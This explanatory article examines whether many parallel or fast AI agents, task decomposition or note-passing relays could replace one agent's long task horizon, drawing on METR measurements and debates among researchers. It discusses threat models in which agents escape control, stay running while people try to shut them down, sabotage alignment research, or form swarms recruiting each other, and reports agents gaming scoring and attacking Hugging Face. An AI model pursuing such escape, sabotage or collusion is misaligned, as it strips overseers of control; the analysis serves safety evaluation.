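# Can many fast AI agents or chains of short tasks replace one agent's long task horizon?

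## What a task horizon measures, and what it leaves out

An AI agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work towards a goal, for example by running code, reading the errors and trying again. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons over time is now one of the best-known illustrations of AI progress.

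Safety researchers also use the horizon as a warning sign. An agent that fails at anything longer than an afternoon's work seems unlikely to carry out a months-long project that escapes human control. But the figure describes one agent on one task. A company can instead start thousands of instances (running copies of a model, each with its own context and budget), run them faster than people work, or cut a long project into subtasks that a single instance can finish. Researchers disagree about how far these methods can replace a long horizon, and much of the disagreement stems from what the figure measures.

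### How METR builds the figure

To measure the length of a task, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. METR gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, draws on more than 800 such attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Its 170 tasks range from single steps that take a second to projects of up to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the agent picks out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a trading program for a graphics processor, with the goal of making it 30 times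 faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, describes the current procedure for testing agents. METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. It then does six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring and check that the token budget was large enough. The published horizon does not include the budget, so two agents with the same horizon may have cost very different amounts to run.

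The last step is a curve. Kwa and colleagues model the chance of success as

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

where t is the human time for the task, h and β are numbers that the fit finds for each agent, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. With natural logarithms and a β of 1, the odds of success are simply h divided by t. An agent with a two-hour horizon then has odds of four to one, or 80%, on a half-hour task, and odds of one to four, or 20%, on an eight-hour task. The agents that Kwa and colleagues tested came out near this case, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

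Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon drastically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, extrapolated the same curve to 99% reliability and found that a one-hour horizon shrank to less than a minute. In a later note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa estimated that a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, far more than METR has.

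The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Using extra attempts to make up for a short horizon should therefore help mostly on the mixed third.

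### The figures in late 2026

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a task horizon of about two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. On METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is at about 12 hours, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at 16 hours or more. When METR added the Mythos result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

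Horizon estimates for the strongest agents are noisy because METR has too few hard tasks. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs both tasks it solves and tasks it fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite, as the newsletter Understanding AI explained. David Rein of METR stressed that the organisation meant it when it called that result extremely noisy. Estimates were already uncertain before then. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which alone lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

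Another weakness of the long tasks is that most of their human completion times are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's newest measurements, dated 20 November 2026, appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. The week figure is rounded and second-hand, but it fits the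 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had extrapolated from Anthropic's internal capability index.

Small differences between published growth rates mean little. Kwa and colleagues found that task horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. In January, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 because METR changed the set of tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is not evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks have changed again.

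The November tests also included work that a program can't grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can therefore have a horizon of a working week on software tasks with checkable answers and still be poor at choosing which tasks are worth a week of work.

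### What counts as one task

METR has had to correct the common misreading that the horizon is how long an agent can run on its own. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Kwa describes agents' horizon as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate". Much of the later argument depends on the word "serial", which means that each step has to wait for the one before.

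The other misreading is to treat a large amount of work as a long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way, since many people, or many parallel calls to a model, could share the reading. METR's tasks are meant to be coherent units that can't be trivially split. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

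The suite deliberately leaves out the kind of work that extra instances would help with most. That is sensible for measuring what one agent can do by itself, but it means a short horizon doesn't limit how much divisible work a large group of agents could do. The suite also leaves out cooperation. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. He adds that if an agent had a three-year horizon, there would be no right answer to whether it could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback, because no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a human.

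Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen than for software tasks, partly because models are bad at interpreting images. Epoch AI argues that if researchers had measured horizons on chess instead, programs from the early 1990s would have appeared to have horizons of hours or days.

Even within software, the time a task takes depends on who does it. METR times people who are new to the problem, like a new contractor. On a set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. This accounts for some of the gap that Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found between METR's chart and daily work inside AI companies. Using data that OpenAI and Google released, he calculated that agents reach 80% success on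 real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison depends partly on Naam's judgement, because he had already adjusted OpenAI's number upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Even an 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would be too small to explain either gap fully. The messiness of real work probably explains part of the rest, since Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

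The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If that is right, cutting five-hour tasks into half-hour ones would help an agent a good deal, but cutting half-hour tasks into two-minute ones would help little.

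### Why evaluators treat the horizon as a warning sign

Kwa and colleagues justify measuring task horizons by warning that sufficiently capable AI systems could develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on their own, or replicate themselves and adapt outside human control. Many leading developers have promised to choose each model's safeguards according to its measured capabilities, and METR prioritizes horizon measurements that will inform assessments of autonomy risk.

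Dangerous autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human help, work that could take AI systems out of human control. An agent would have it if it could sustain itself outside its developer's systems, which would require obtaining money and computers, copying itself onto them, and keeping the copies running while people tried to shut them down. An agent that could automate AI research would also have it, because it could improve its successors with nobody checking the work. So would an agent that could sabotage that research unnoticed. Weapons development is a borderline case because it requires much the same persistence, but the danger may come from a person who asked for the weapon.

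These all look like long projects full of setbacks, closer to METR's debugging example than to a stack of mathematics problems. The warning sign rests on an inference from that resemblance, that no agent can do such things while the best agents have short horizons. The inference is reasonable for a single agent but much weaker for a company or an attacker with a large budget. METR studied a whole company and its use of models in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up AI research. METR estimated, by Naam's account, that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research was likely responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders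 can do little to check the judgement.

### Three possible substitutes

The simplest substitute for a long task horizon is running more instances of an agent. For example, a thousand instances could search ten million words of stolen email for a few incriminating sentences by reading 10,000 words each. None would need a horizon longer than the time a person takes to read a long report.

Serial speed is how many times faster one instance does the same sequence of work than a human expert. At ten times human speed, an instance would finish a 40-hour job in four hours. Speed doesn't improve its chance of success on a given attempt, and an agent that loses track of a 40-hour project will lose track of it sooner. But speed leaves time to start again, and it may let the agent finish before anyone notices what it is doing.

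Decomposition means cutting a long task into subtasks short enough for one instance to finish. In the eight-hour trading-program task, one instance might find the slow parts of the program, another rewrite the worst of them and another test the result, each leaving notes for the next. Any task consists of one-second steps, but Epoch AI finds it absurd to conclude that a system able to do every one-second task could in principle automate the entire economy, because each step depends on the context of the others and it is hard to tell which step caused a failure. Someone also has to decide how to divide the task. An agent that does this, assigns the subtasks to other instances and combines the results is called an orchestrator, and it may need the skill that decomposition was meant to make unnecessary.

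These substitutes, alone or together, might produce dangerous autonomy while each agent still has a short horizon. Whether they could depends heavily on how much of a dangerous project resembles the thousand mathematics problems and how much resembles the debugging.

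## The view that many fast instances can do without a long horizon

The idea that ordinary minds could become very powerful through speed or numbers is older than today's agents. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as quoted on the EA Forum. Only the third kind, a quality superintelligence, needs better individual minds. It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

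According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought collectives are especially good at tasks that split into parts, and that they improve with more members or better organisation. He also thought each kind of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. So a collective that is only good at divisible work might still design a better single mind, if enough of the design work is divisible.

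Making an agent faster isn't the same as adding more agents, though. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one. A fast mind can also work through steps that depend on each other, and it doesn't have to spend effort keeping colleagues informed.

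Bostrom was writing about superhuman ability, and a dangerous project may need much less than that. The argument that short-horizon agents could carry one out has several steps, and different authors defend different ones. In its strongest form, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and attackers can run a very large number of instances at once, each working many times faster than a person.
2. Much of the work in a dangerous project divides into subtasks that one short-horizon instance can finish.
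3. Extra instances add new ideas and skills instead of repeating each other.
4. Instances can divide the work, share what they learn and combine the results, even if none of them could manage the whole project alone.
5. A group can keep moving towards a dangerous outcome even if each instance cares only about the task in front of it.

Conclusion: a group of agents could have dangerous autonomy while every agent in it still has a short task horizon.

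### Numbers and speed

The best-known illustration of premise 1 comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned for particular jobs. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine advising a head of state about 50 million such geniuses, who take ten cognitive actions for every one a person takes.

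Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people to overpower them. Using published estimates of the computing power needed to train and run a human-level model, he calculated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces.

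Running costs are also falling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. According to the paper, it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances running orders of magnitude faster than today would amount to superintelligence.

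These authors all assume agents with at least human-level ability. Amodei's geniuses are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and each can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. His example therefore supports the claim that numbers and speed can achieve a great deal once agents are good at long tasks. It gives little support for the same claim about agents that lose track of a project after an afternoon. With those agents, premise 1 still provides a huge amount of labour, but the argument depends on the other premises to show how that labour adds up to a finished project.

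The dispute over speed is about premise 1. Amodei concedes that the physical world, or the software an instance uses, may limit how fast the instance can work. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI researchers, who would still have to wait for experiments to finish no matter how fast they thought.

### Dividing the work and adding to it

Amodei's case for premise 2, that much of the work can be divided, comes from biology. He thinks a small number of discoveries, often of new tools, drive most of the field's progress, and that many of them, perhaps most, don't depend on each other. His example of one that could have come earlier is CRISPR gene editing. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made, many teams could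 look for them at once.

He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments need a certain number of rounds. So even an optimist about parallel work thinks the serial part of the job limits how fast it can go.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) applies premise 2 to the economy. It argues that groups of agents offer large gains only on tasks that split into subtasks without much shared context. Epoch AI calls the share of such tasks an open problem, but believes they make up most economically relevant work. This is a judgement, and it may not hold for dangerous projects. Checking thousands of computer systems for a known weakness is easy to divide among agents. Staying online while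 people try to shut the agents down is much harder to divide, because each move depends on what the defenders have just done. Critics who think that long projects are mostly serial, and need one agent that can hold them together, reject premise 2.

The case for premise 3, that extra instances add something new, is strongest when agents have different tools. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. The paper describes a group that produces a financial analysis. An orchestrator asks one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to write code that analyses the trends, then combines the results into a summary. The group can produce this analysis without a more capable model, though none of its agents could do so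 alone.

It is less clear what a thousand copies of one model with the same tools would add. Genewein and colleagues argue that human organisations gain from both parallel work and the diversity that comes with specialisation. In today's AI groups, they write, specialisation is often superficial, and efficiency gains often come from parallel work instead. They call it an open research question how far copies with different prompts can improve on each other's thinking. The dispute over repeated ideas is about the premise that copies can add to each other's work, which currently has the least support of the five. This premise matters less for work such as searching documents, where copies only have to search different material, than for research that is stuck for lack of an idea.

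### Training agents to cooperate

Premise 4 is that instances can organise themselves. People did much of the organising in early multi-agent systems. In Claude Research, several instances of Claude investigate a question together. Anthropic wrote prompts that set the helpers' roles and specified how many to start. The system outperformed a single instance of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many gains of this kind to the extra tokens. Several instances can make good use of more text than one could handle in a single context.

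In August 2025, Epoch AI forecast that such hand-written arrangements would fade. Developers used to tell models to "think step by step", until training made the instruction unnecessary. Epoch AI expected that models would similarly learn, by trial and error, how many helpers to start, how to split a task and how to handle conflicts between agents that edit the same files. It thought major laboratories might announce such training within a year or two.

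The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the orchestrator starts up to 100 helper agents and coordinates up to 1,500 steps. The reward covers both the quality of the result and working in parallel. Moonshot AI hasn't published the full method, so outsiders can't easily check how much the training contributed.

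*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) measures separately how much a group of agents gains from learning to coordinate and from learning to do the work. Its agents coordinate through bids. Before training, the group earned an average reward of 15.4. Training only the bidding raised this to 21.5, and training only the actions raised it to 27.2. Training both raised it to 41.5, a larger gain than the other two combined. Two other coordination methods, applied to the same trained agents, reached only 20.9 and 25.4.

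These results support Epoch AI's forecast that training will make teams better, but rewards and step counts don't measure how long a project a team can complete. The dispute over who makes the plan is whether premise 4 can hold without an orchestrator that itself has a long horizon. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of agents might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could find and use each other's skills directly, but they present this as a future possibility.

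### Dangerous groups of short-sighted agents

A malicious person can give a group of agents a harmful goal. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a cyber espionage campaign into subtasks and other instances of Claude to carry them out. Premise 5, the most surprising part of the argument, matters when nobody has given the agents such a goal.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argued in August 2026 that coordination among present agents could set up a later loss of control even if each model stays mostly myopic. A myopic model cares only about its current task or reward, so it has no reason to prepare for anything after the task ends. That makes it look much safer than a model that secretly pursues the same goal wherever it runs, which is what many researchers worry about most.

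Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation makes a related argument in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), and credits its core to a post by Hu and Mallen on indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. The process he describes resembles natural selection, so no agent has to plan the outcome. An agent with a modest goal can usually reach it alone, while one with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and recruit others, so groups will tend to form around the more ambitious goals. Within a group, goals that make agents want influence should spread best. If people or accidents break up some groups, the groups with the most persistent goals are the most likely to remain.

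Anderson also points out that instances of one model can fail together. Thousands of agents may work in the same company codebase, and something in it that misleads one could mislead the rest. The damage could be indirect, and one of his examples is coordinated sabotage that makes future AI systems harder to align with human intentions.

Anderson calls the evidence for ambitious groups mixed. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have looked for each other mainly after getting stuck, as his account of how groups form would predict. But the group's aims stayed narrow and concerned its cybersecurity tests. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how misaligned behaviour spreads between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. Premise 5 therefore describes a plausible mechanism, but only one partial example supports it.

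The training that Epoch AI has forecast could make agents more likely to defer to other agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training its agents to work under an orchestrator played an important role in making them defer in this way. Agents that learn to take on work from a team are more useful to a company, but they may also be easier for a rogue group to recruit.

### What the view means for warning signs

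If the argument is right, a warning based on one agent's task horizon could come too late. Suppose a company promises stricter safeguards once a model's horizon reaches a month of work, and a team of agents can complete projects ten times longer than any member could alone. The team could then do month-long projects when the model's horizon was about three days. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal cites for recent models, the warning would come about a year late. Nobody has established that the factor is ten, and it probably varies greatly between kinds of work. If it were close to one, the horizon would be a good warning sign.

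There might also be no warning. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to use cheap, specialised agents for most tasks because a frontier model is rarely worth its price. A group of such agents could become dangerous even if no member crosses a threshold meant for the strongest models. They also think a better system for distributing tasks among existing agents could suddenly make a group much more capable. A rule requiring tests before each model release would miss this change because it wouldn't involve a new model.

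Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete. They add that there might be no clear moment when a patchwork arrives, in which case the trend would be more informative than any single threshold. As of August 2026, Anderson had found little testing of this kind in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic multi-agent evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

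## The view that long projects still need one long horizon

The classic argument against replacing one capable worker with many comes from software management. Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and added programmers when the project fell behind schedule. He later concluded that this had delayed it even more. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated the lesson now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

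One reason is that the people who know the project have to stop work to train newcomers. Another is communication. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 links between them, so ten workers have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950. Some tasks also can't be divided at all. Brooks compares them to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women take part.

Brooks gives the example of three people who have four months to do a job of 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager calculates that the job needs 4.5 people and hires two more. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two do two person-months of work. Seven person-months remain for the final month, but five people can do only five. The project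 is late even without counting the extra work of dividing the tasks again among five people and testing for longer. In a passage that Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law* quotes, Brooks predicts that hiring still more people would yield "a poorer product, later" than giving the original three a new schedule.

The entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains that the benefit of extra programmers grows in proportion to their number, but the work of coordinating them and merging what they produce grows with the square of that number. If each link between two people took up 2% of one person's working time, ten people would do the work of about nine, fifty would do the work of about 25, and a hundred would do the work of one.

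That calculation assumes that everyone talks to everyone. A hundred workers who report only to a manager need just 100 links, but then the manager has to understand how a hundred pieces of work fit together. The Jargon File also says that Brooks's law isn't the whole story, citing open-source software, where many loosely organised volunteers work on the same program.

Brooks admitted to oversimplifying outrageously, and his reasons apply unevenly to AI. A fresh instance can read a project's notes in minutes, and a developer can start a hundred instances from one saved context, so bringing new workers up to speed takes much less time and effort. Agents can also message each other with little effort, though reading the messages uses up context. But extra instances are no better than extra people at shortening a sequence in which each step needs the result of the last.

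Sceptics of the many-instances view add doubts about how well language models keep track of a project. Their case has five premises:

1. Long projects contain long chains of steps that depend on what earlier steps revealed, and extra workers can't shorten those chains.
2. The later steps take detailed knowledge of this particular project, which builds up along the way and isn't in any model's training data.
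3. Notes can't pass enough of that knowledge to a fresh instance, because choosing what to write down already takes a good grasp of the whole project.
4. Adding instances doesn't supply that grasp, and it makes coordination harder.
5. The projects that would amount to dangerous autonomy are of this kind.

On this view, a group of agents therefore can't have dangerous autonomy if every agent in it has a short task horizon, no matter how many agents there are or how fast they work.

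Brooks's experience supports premises 1 and 4. METR's idea of a long task, one that nobody can trivially split, also fits premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 are newer and more disputed.

### Staying on course

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, made an influential case for something like premise 2 in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He defined genuine agency as "remaining on-target across long inferential distances". In his account, a model begins a task with patterns from its training that describe the task well at first, but the work produces new parts, exceptions and dependencies until those patterns no longer fit. He thought models were still terrible at this stage. Coding agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops that they escaped only by accident. He argued that newer models lasted a little longer because they had more patterns,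 but then failed in the same way.

He also thought that increasingly elaborate scaffolds had brought almost no improvement. He wrote that if models had even the beginnings of real autonomy, the simplest version of AutoGPT, an early 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop, would have brought it out. This inference is weak because an ability can depend on outside support. Human project leaders, for example, rely on calendars, files and colleagues.

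In the discussion under his post, Ruthenis predicted that more training would keep extending task horizons slightly, at steeply rising cost, without models ever learning a general method for staying on course over tasks of any length. Horizons have since grown much more than slightly. He also objected that METR's tasks were unrealistically clean, which made the correct solution the easiest path, and the growth doesn't resolve that objection.

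One commenter thought training in many varied environments would teach a general skill at long tasks. He gave even odds that AI could stand in for a really good software engineer at a leading AI company by 2028. Ruthenis expected agents to automate parts of software engineering but to go off track when given the whole job.

### Whether one worker can take over from another

Another commenter, also pessimistic about language models, argued that they struggle with large amounts of interconnected information specific to one situation. Someone who builds a company or a new software system gradually learns who does what, which constraints are unusual and which parts depend on each other. This information isn't on the internet, so a model has to hold it in its context window, the limited text it can take in at once. Models take in such information faster than people over seconds or minutes, but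 people can keep deepening their understanding for months.

A long task doesn't necessarily involve this kind of knowledge. To test whether a task does, the commenter imagined that Alice's employer replaces her partway through it with Bob, a clever generalist with no background in the task. If Bob can carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a look at her notes, the task is "tag-team-able". The commenter expected future models to manage such tasks even when they are long, since a fresh instance could do what Bob does, but didn't think this would be enough for AI to transform the world.

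The test also explains why models do very well in programming contests but struggle with old, idiosyncratic codebases. A contest problem comes with everything needed to solve it, while work on an old codebase may depend on decisions that only a few people remember.

Ruthenis replied that few real projects may be so easy to hand over. He added that even when a handover is easy in principle, the agent doing the task may not know that. At each step it has to decide which details to keep, and one that looks irrelevant at first may later explain a failure. Someone who already knew the whole solution could write a short, perfect note, but the agent has to write it without knowing the solution.

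A third participant in the discussion doubted that the distinction mattered much, suggesting that skill at tag-team tasks might already be enough to speed up AI research significantly. This challenges premise 5. AI research includes many experiments that one competent engineer could take over from another, and automating enough of it could itself be dangerous. An escaped agent evading its developer's active search would have less work that could be handed over this way.

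Commenters also discussed bureaucracies, the human version of a chain of handovers. One argued that even an endless supply of workers would need someone competent to divide the problem. Another thought that sceptics underrate bureaucracies because bureaucratic successes rarely make the news. A third answered that real organisations work partly because employees can ignore a bad division of labour and do what is useful. A group of agents might therefore need members who can tell that the plan is wrong, but an agent given a narrow subtask has little chance to do so.

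### What notes leave out

The agents that most need good notes may have the most trouble writing them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* calls this a bootstrap paradox. Claude is unreliable until it has enough context, so it is also unreliable at gathering that context, and all its later work suffers. The commenter's solution is to write down everything that matters and lead the model through a fixed sequence of stages. This works, but the person supplies the grasp of the project that premise 3 is about.

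An essay in Understanding AI raises a related doubt about whether language models can keep learning as they work, recognising new patterns and forming new hunches. One reader went further, arguing that a larger context window wouldn't give a model judgement as good as an expert's, because experts' hunches are trustworthy as a result of making wrong calls and suffering the consequences. The reader's claim is harder to test than the essay's, and it isn't obvious that an agent has to suffer for a mistake to learn from it.

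Taken too far, these objections would also rule out the staff handovers that companies manage all the time. In another online discussion, a sceptical reader imagined a company with one remaining engineer who has to bring a new team up to date. By the same reasoning, the new team could never take over, because the engineer can't put everything into words and nobody kept a record of the meetings where people made the decisions. In practice, new staff often do worse at first, and they may undo something that was there for a good reason, but they can ask questions and learn by working on the code. The comparison suggests that notes don't have to be complete if the successor can recover the missing knowledge with little effort. A fresh instance can rerun old tests faster than a new employee can, but it has less opportunity to learn over months.

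Models' weakness here might also come from how companies train them. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* says that developers probably train models on many more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and use less computing power. A commenter on the post adds that, as far as they know, training runs fit inside one context window, so nothing pushes a model to learn what to keep when the window fills up. If so, premise 3 could be true of today's models but false of models trained on handovers. A commenter under Ruthenis's post expected the problem to disappear once developers gave models a good substitute for human memory, and guessed in 2025 that they were 25–30% of the way there.

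Engineers are already building parts of that substitute. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, argues that besides a capable model, agents on long jobs need, among other things, sessions that survive interruptions, independent checks of the work and a memory that can be corrected. Correction matters because a false note can mislead every instance that reads it. The need for these tools supports premise 3 for a model without them. But if the tools work, an agent could hand over a project too large for a single context.

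### What the view implies for risk

If the five premises hold, a short horizon remains reassuring no matter how many instances run. Extra or faster copies of a one-day agent would get more one-day jobs done, but they couldn't together carry out a year-long campaign in which every move depends on the one before. An evaluator could then set safeguards by testing one instance.

In support of this view, one sceptic argues that AI companies have so much money that they would already have hired more people if they lacked only competent, mid-level engineering labour. That they haven't suggests something else limits their research. The reply was that human hires aren't a fair comparison, because AI engineers would be nearly free and work around the clock at ten times the speed. But this reply is about AI engineers roughly as good as a company's median engineering hire, so it doesn't show that weaker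 agents could make up for their short horizon.

Even if the view is right, large groups of short-horizon agents could be dangerous, since thousands of one-day break-ins could do enormous damage without any agent holding a long plan. The view also becomes less reassuring as individual horizons grow, and it already rules out fewer projects than it did when Ruthenis wrote.

### What would refute it

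Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written after the release of Opus 4.6, reports very large and impressive software demonstrations with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds. This counts against Ruthenis's claim that scaffolds add almost nothing. But these tasks are easy to check, and a good set of tests reduces some of what the agents need to remember, since an instance that knows nothing of the project's history can still see which test fails. Sceptics could accept these results and still deny that they extend to work without such tests.

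A handover experiment would test premise 3 more directly. Researchers could give a relay of fresh instances a project ten times longer than the model's task horizon, with each instance passing on only its notes and files. The project would include information that no model could have met in training, and the instances would have to write the notes themselves and work without a ready-made plan. For comparison, one instance would attempt the same project alone with the same total budget. If the relay finished about as often as the model finishes tasks within its horizon, the notes would be passing on what the sceptics think notes can't.

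Premise 2 needs tests with messier material. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan Team and Fudan University, tests whether models can learn from everyday context such as group conversations, personal archives and records of people's behaviour. If models reliably succeeded on such material, that would weaken the claim that they can't handle particular knowledge, though it wouldn't show that they can pass it on.

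Premise 4 would fail if larger groups of agents completed longer projects, not just more of them, when the steps depended on each other and the orchestrator's own horizon was short. If the orchestrator had a long horizon, it could be the one long-horizon agent that the sceptics say a project needs. The strongest evidence against the conclusion would be a group of short-horizon agents that kept a dangerous project going for weeks, without a human plan, while people tried to stop it.

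## How fast agents work and how human hours convert to clock hours

The many-instances view relies on agents working much faster than people, but nobody has a single figure for how much faster. METR, which gives agents and people the same tasks, says agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. It attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go, while a person writes part of it, tests it and rewrites it. The agent also has less to look up, and many agents produce code much faster than human engineers. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and how the agent is set up.

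The comparison covers only successful attempts, so it makes agents look faster than they are. Suppose an agent needs a quarter of the human time but succeeds on half its attempts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and attempts succeed or fail independently, the agent needs two attempts on average and is only twice as fast as a person. Someone or something also has to detect the failures.

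Failed attempts can also take much longer than successful ones. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Google's Gemma model on data-analysis tasks. With reasoning off, the model failed in 95.4% of its 2,757 attempts to edit files. One run lasted 786 rounds of tool calls, while runs with reasoning on averaged 18. A faster model would have got through the failed edits sooner but been no closer to finishing.

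The people whose work METR times are new to the problem, so an agent four times as fast as they are could still be slower than someone who knows the code.

### Where an agent's time goes

An agent repeatedly writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, then waits while the tool runs a program, loads a web page or searches a database. Faster models and chips shorten only the writing time.

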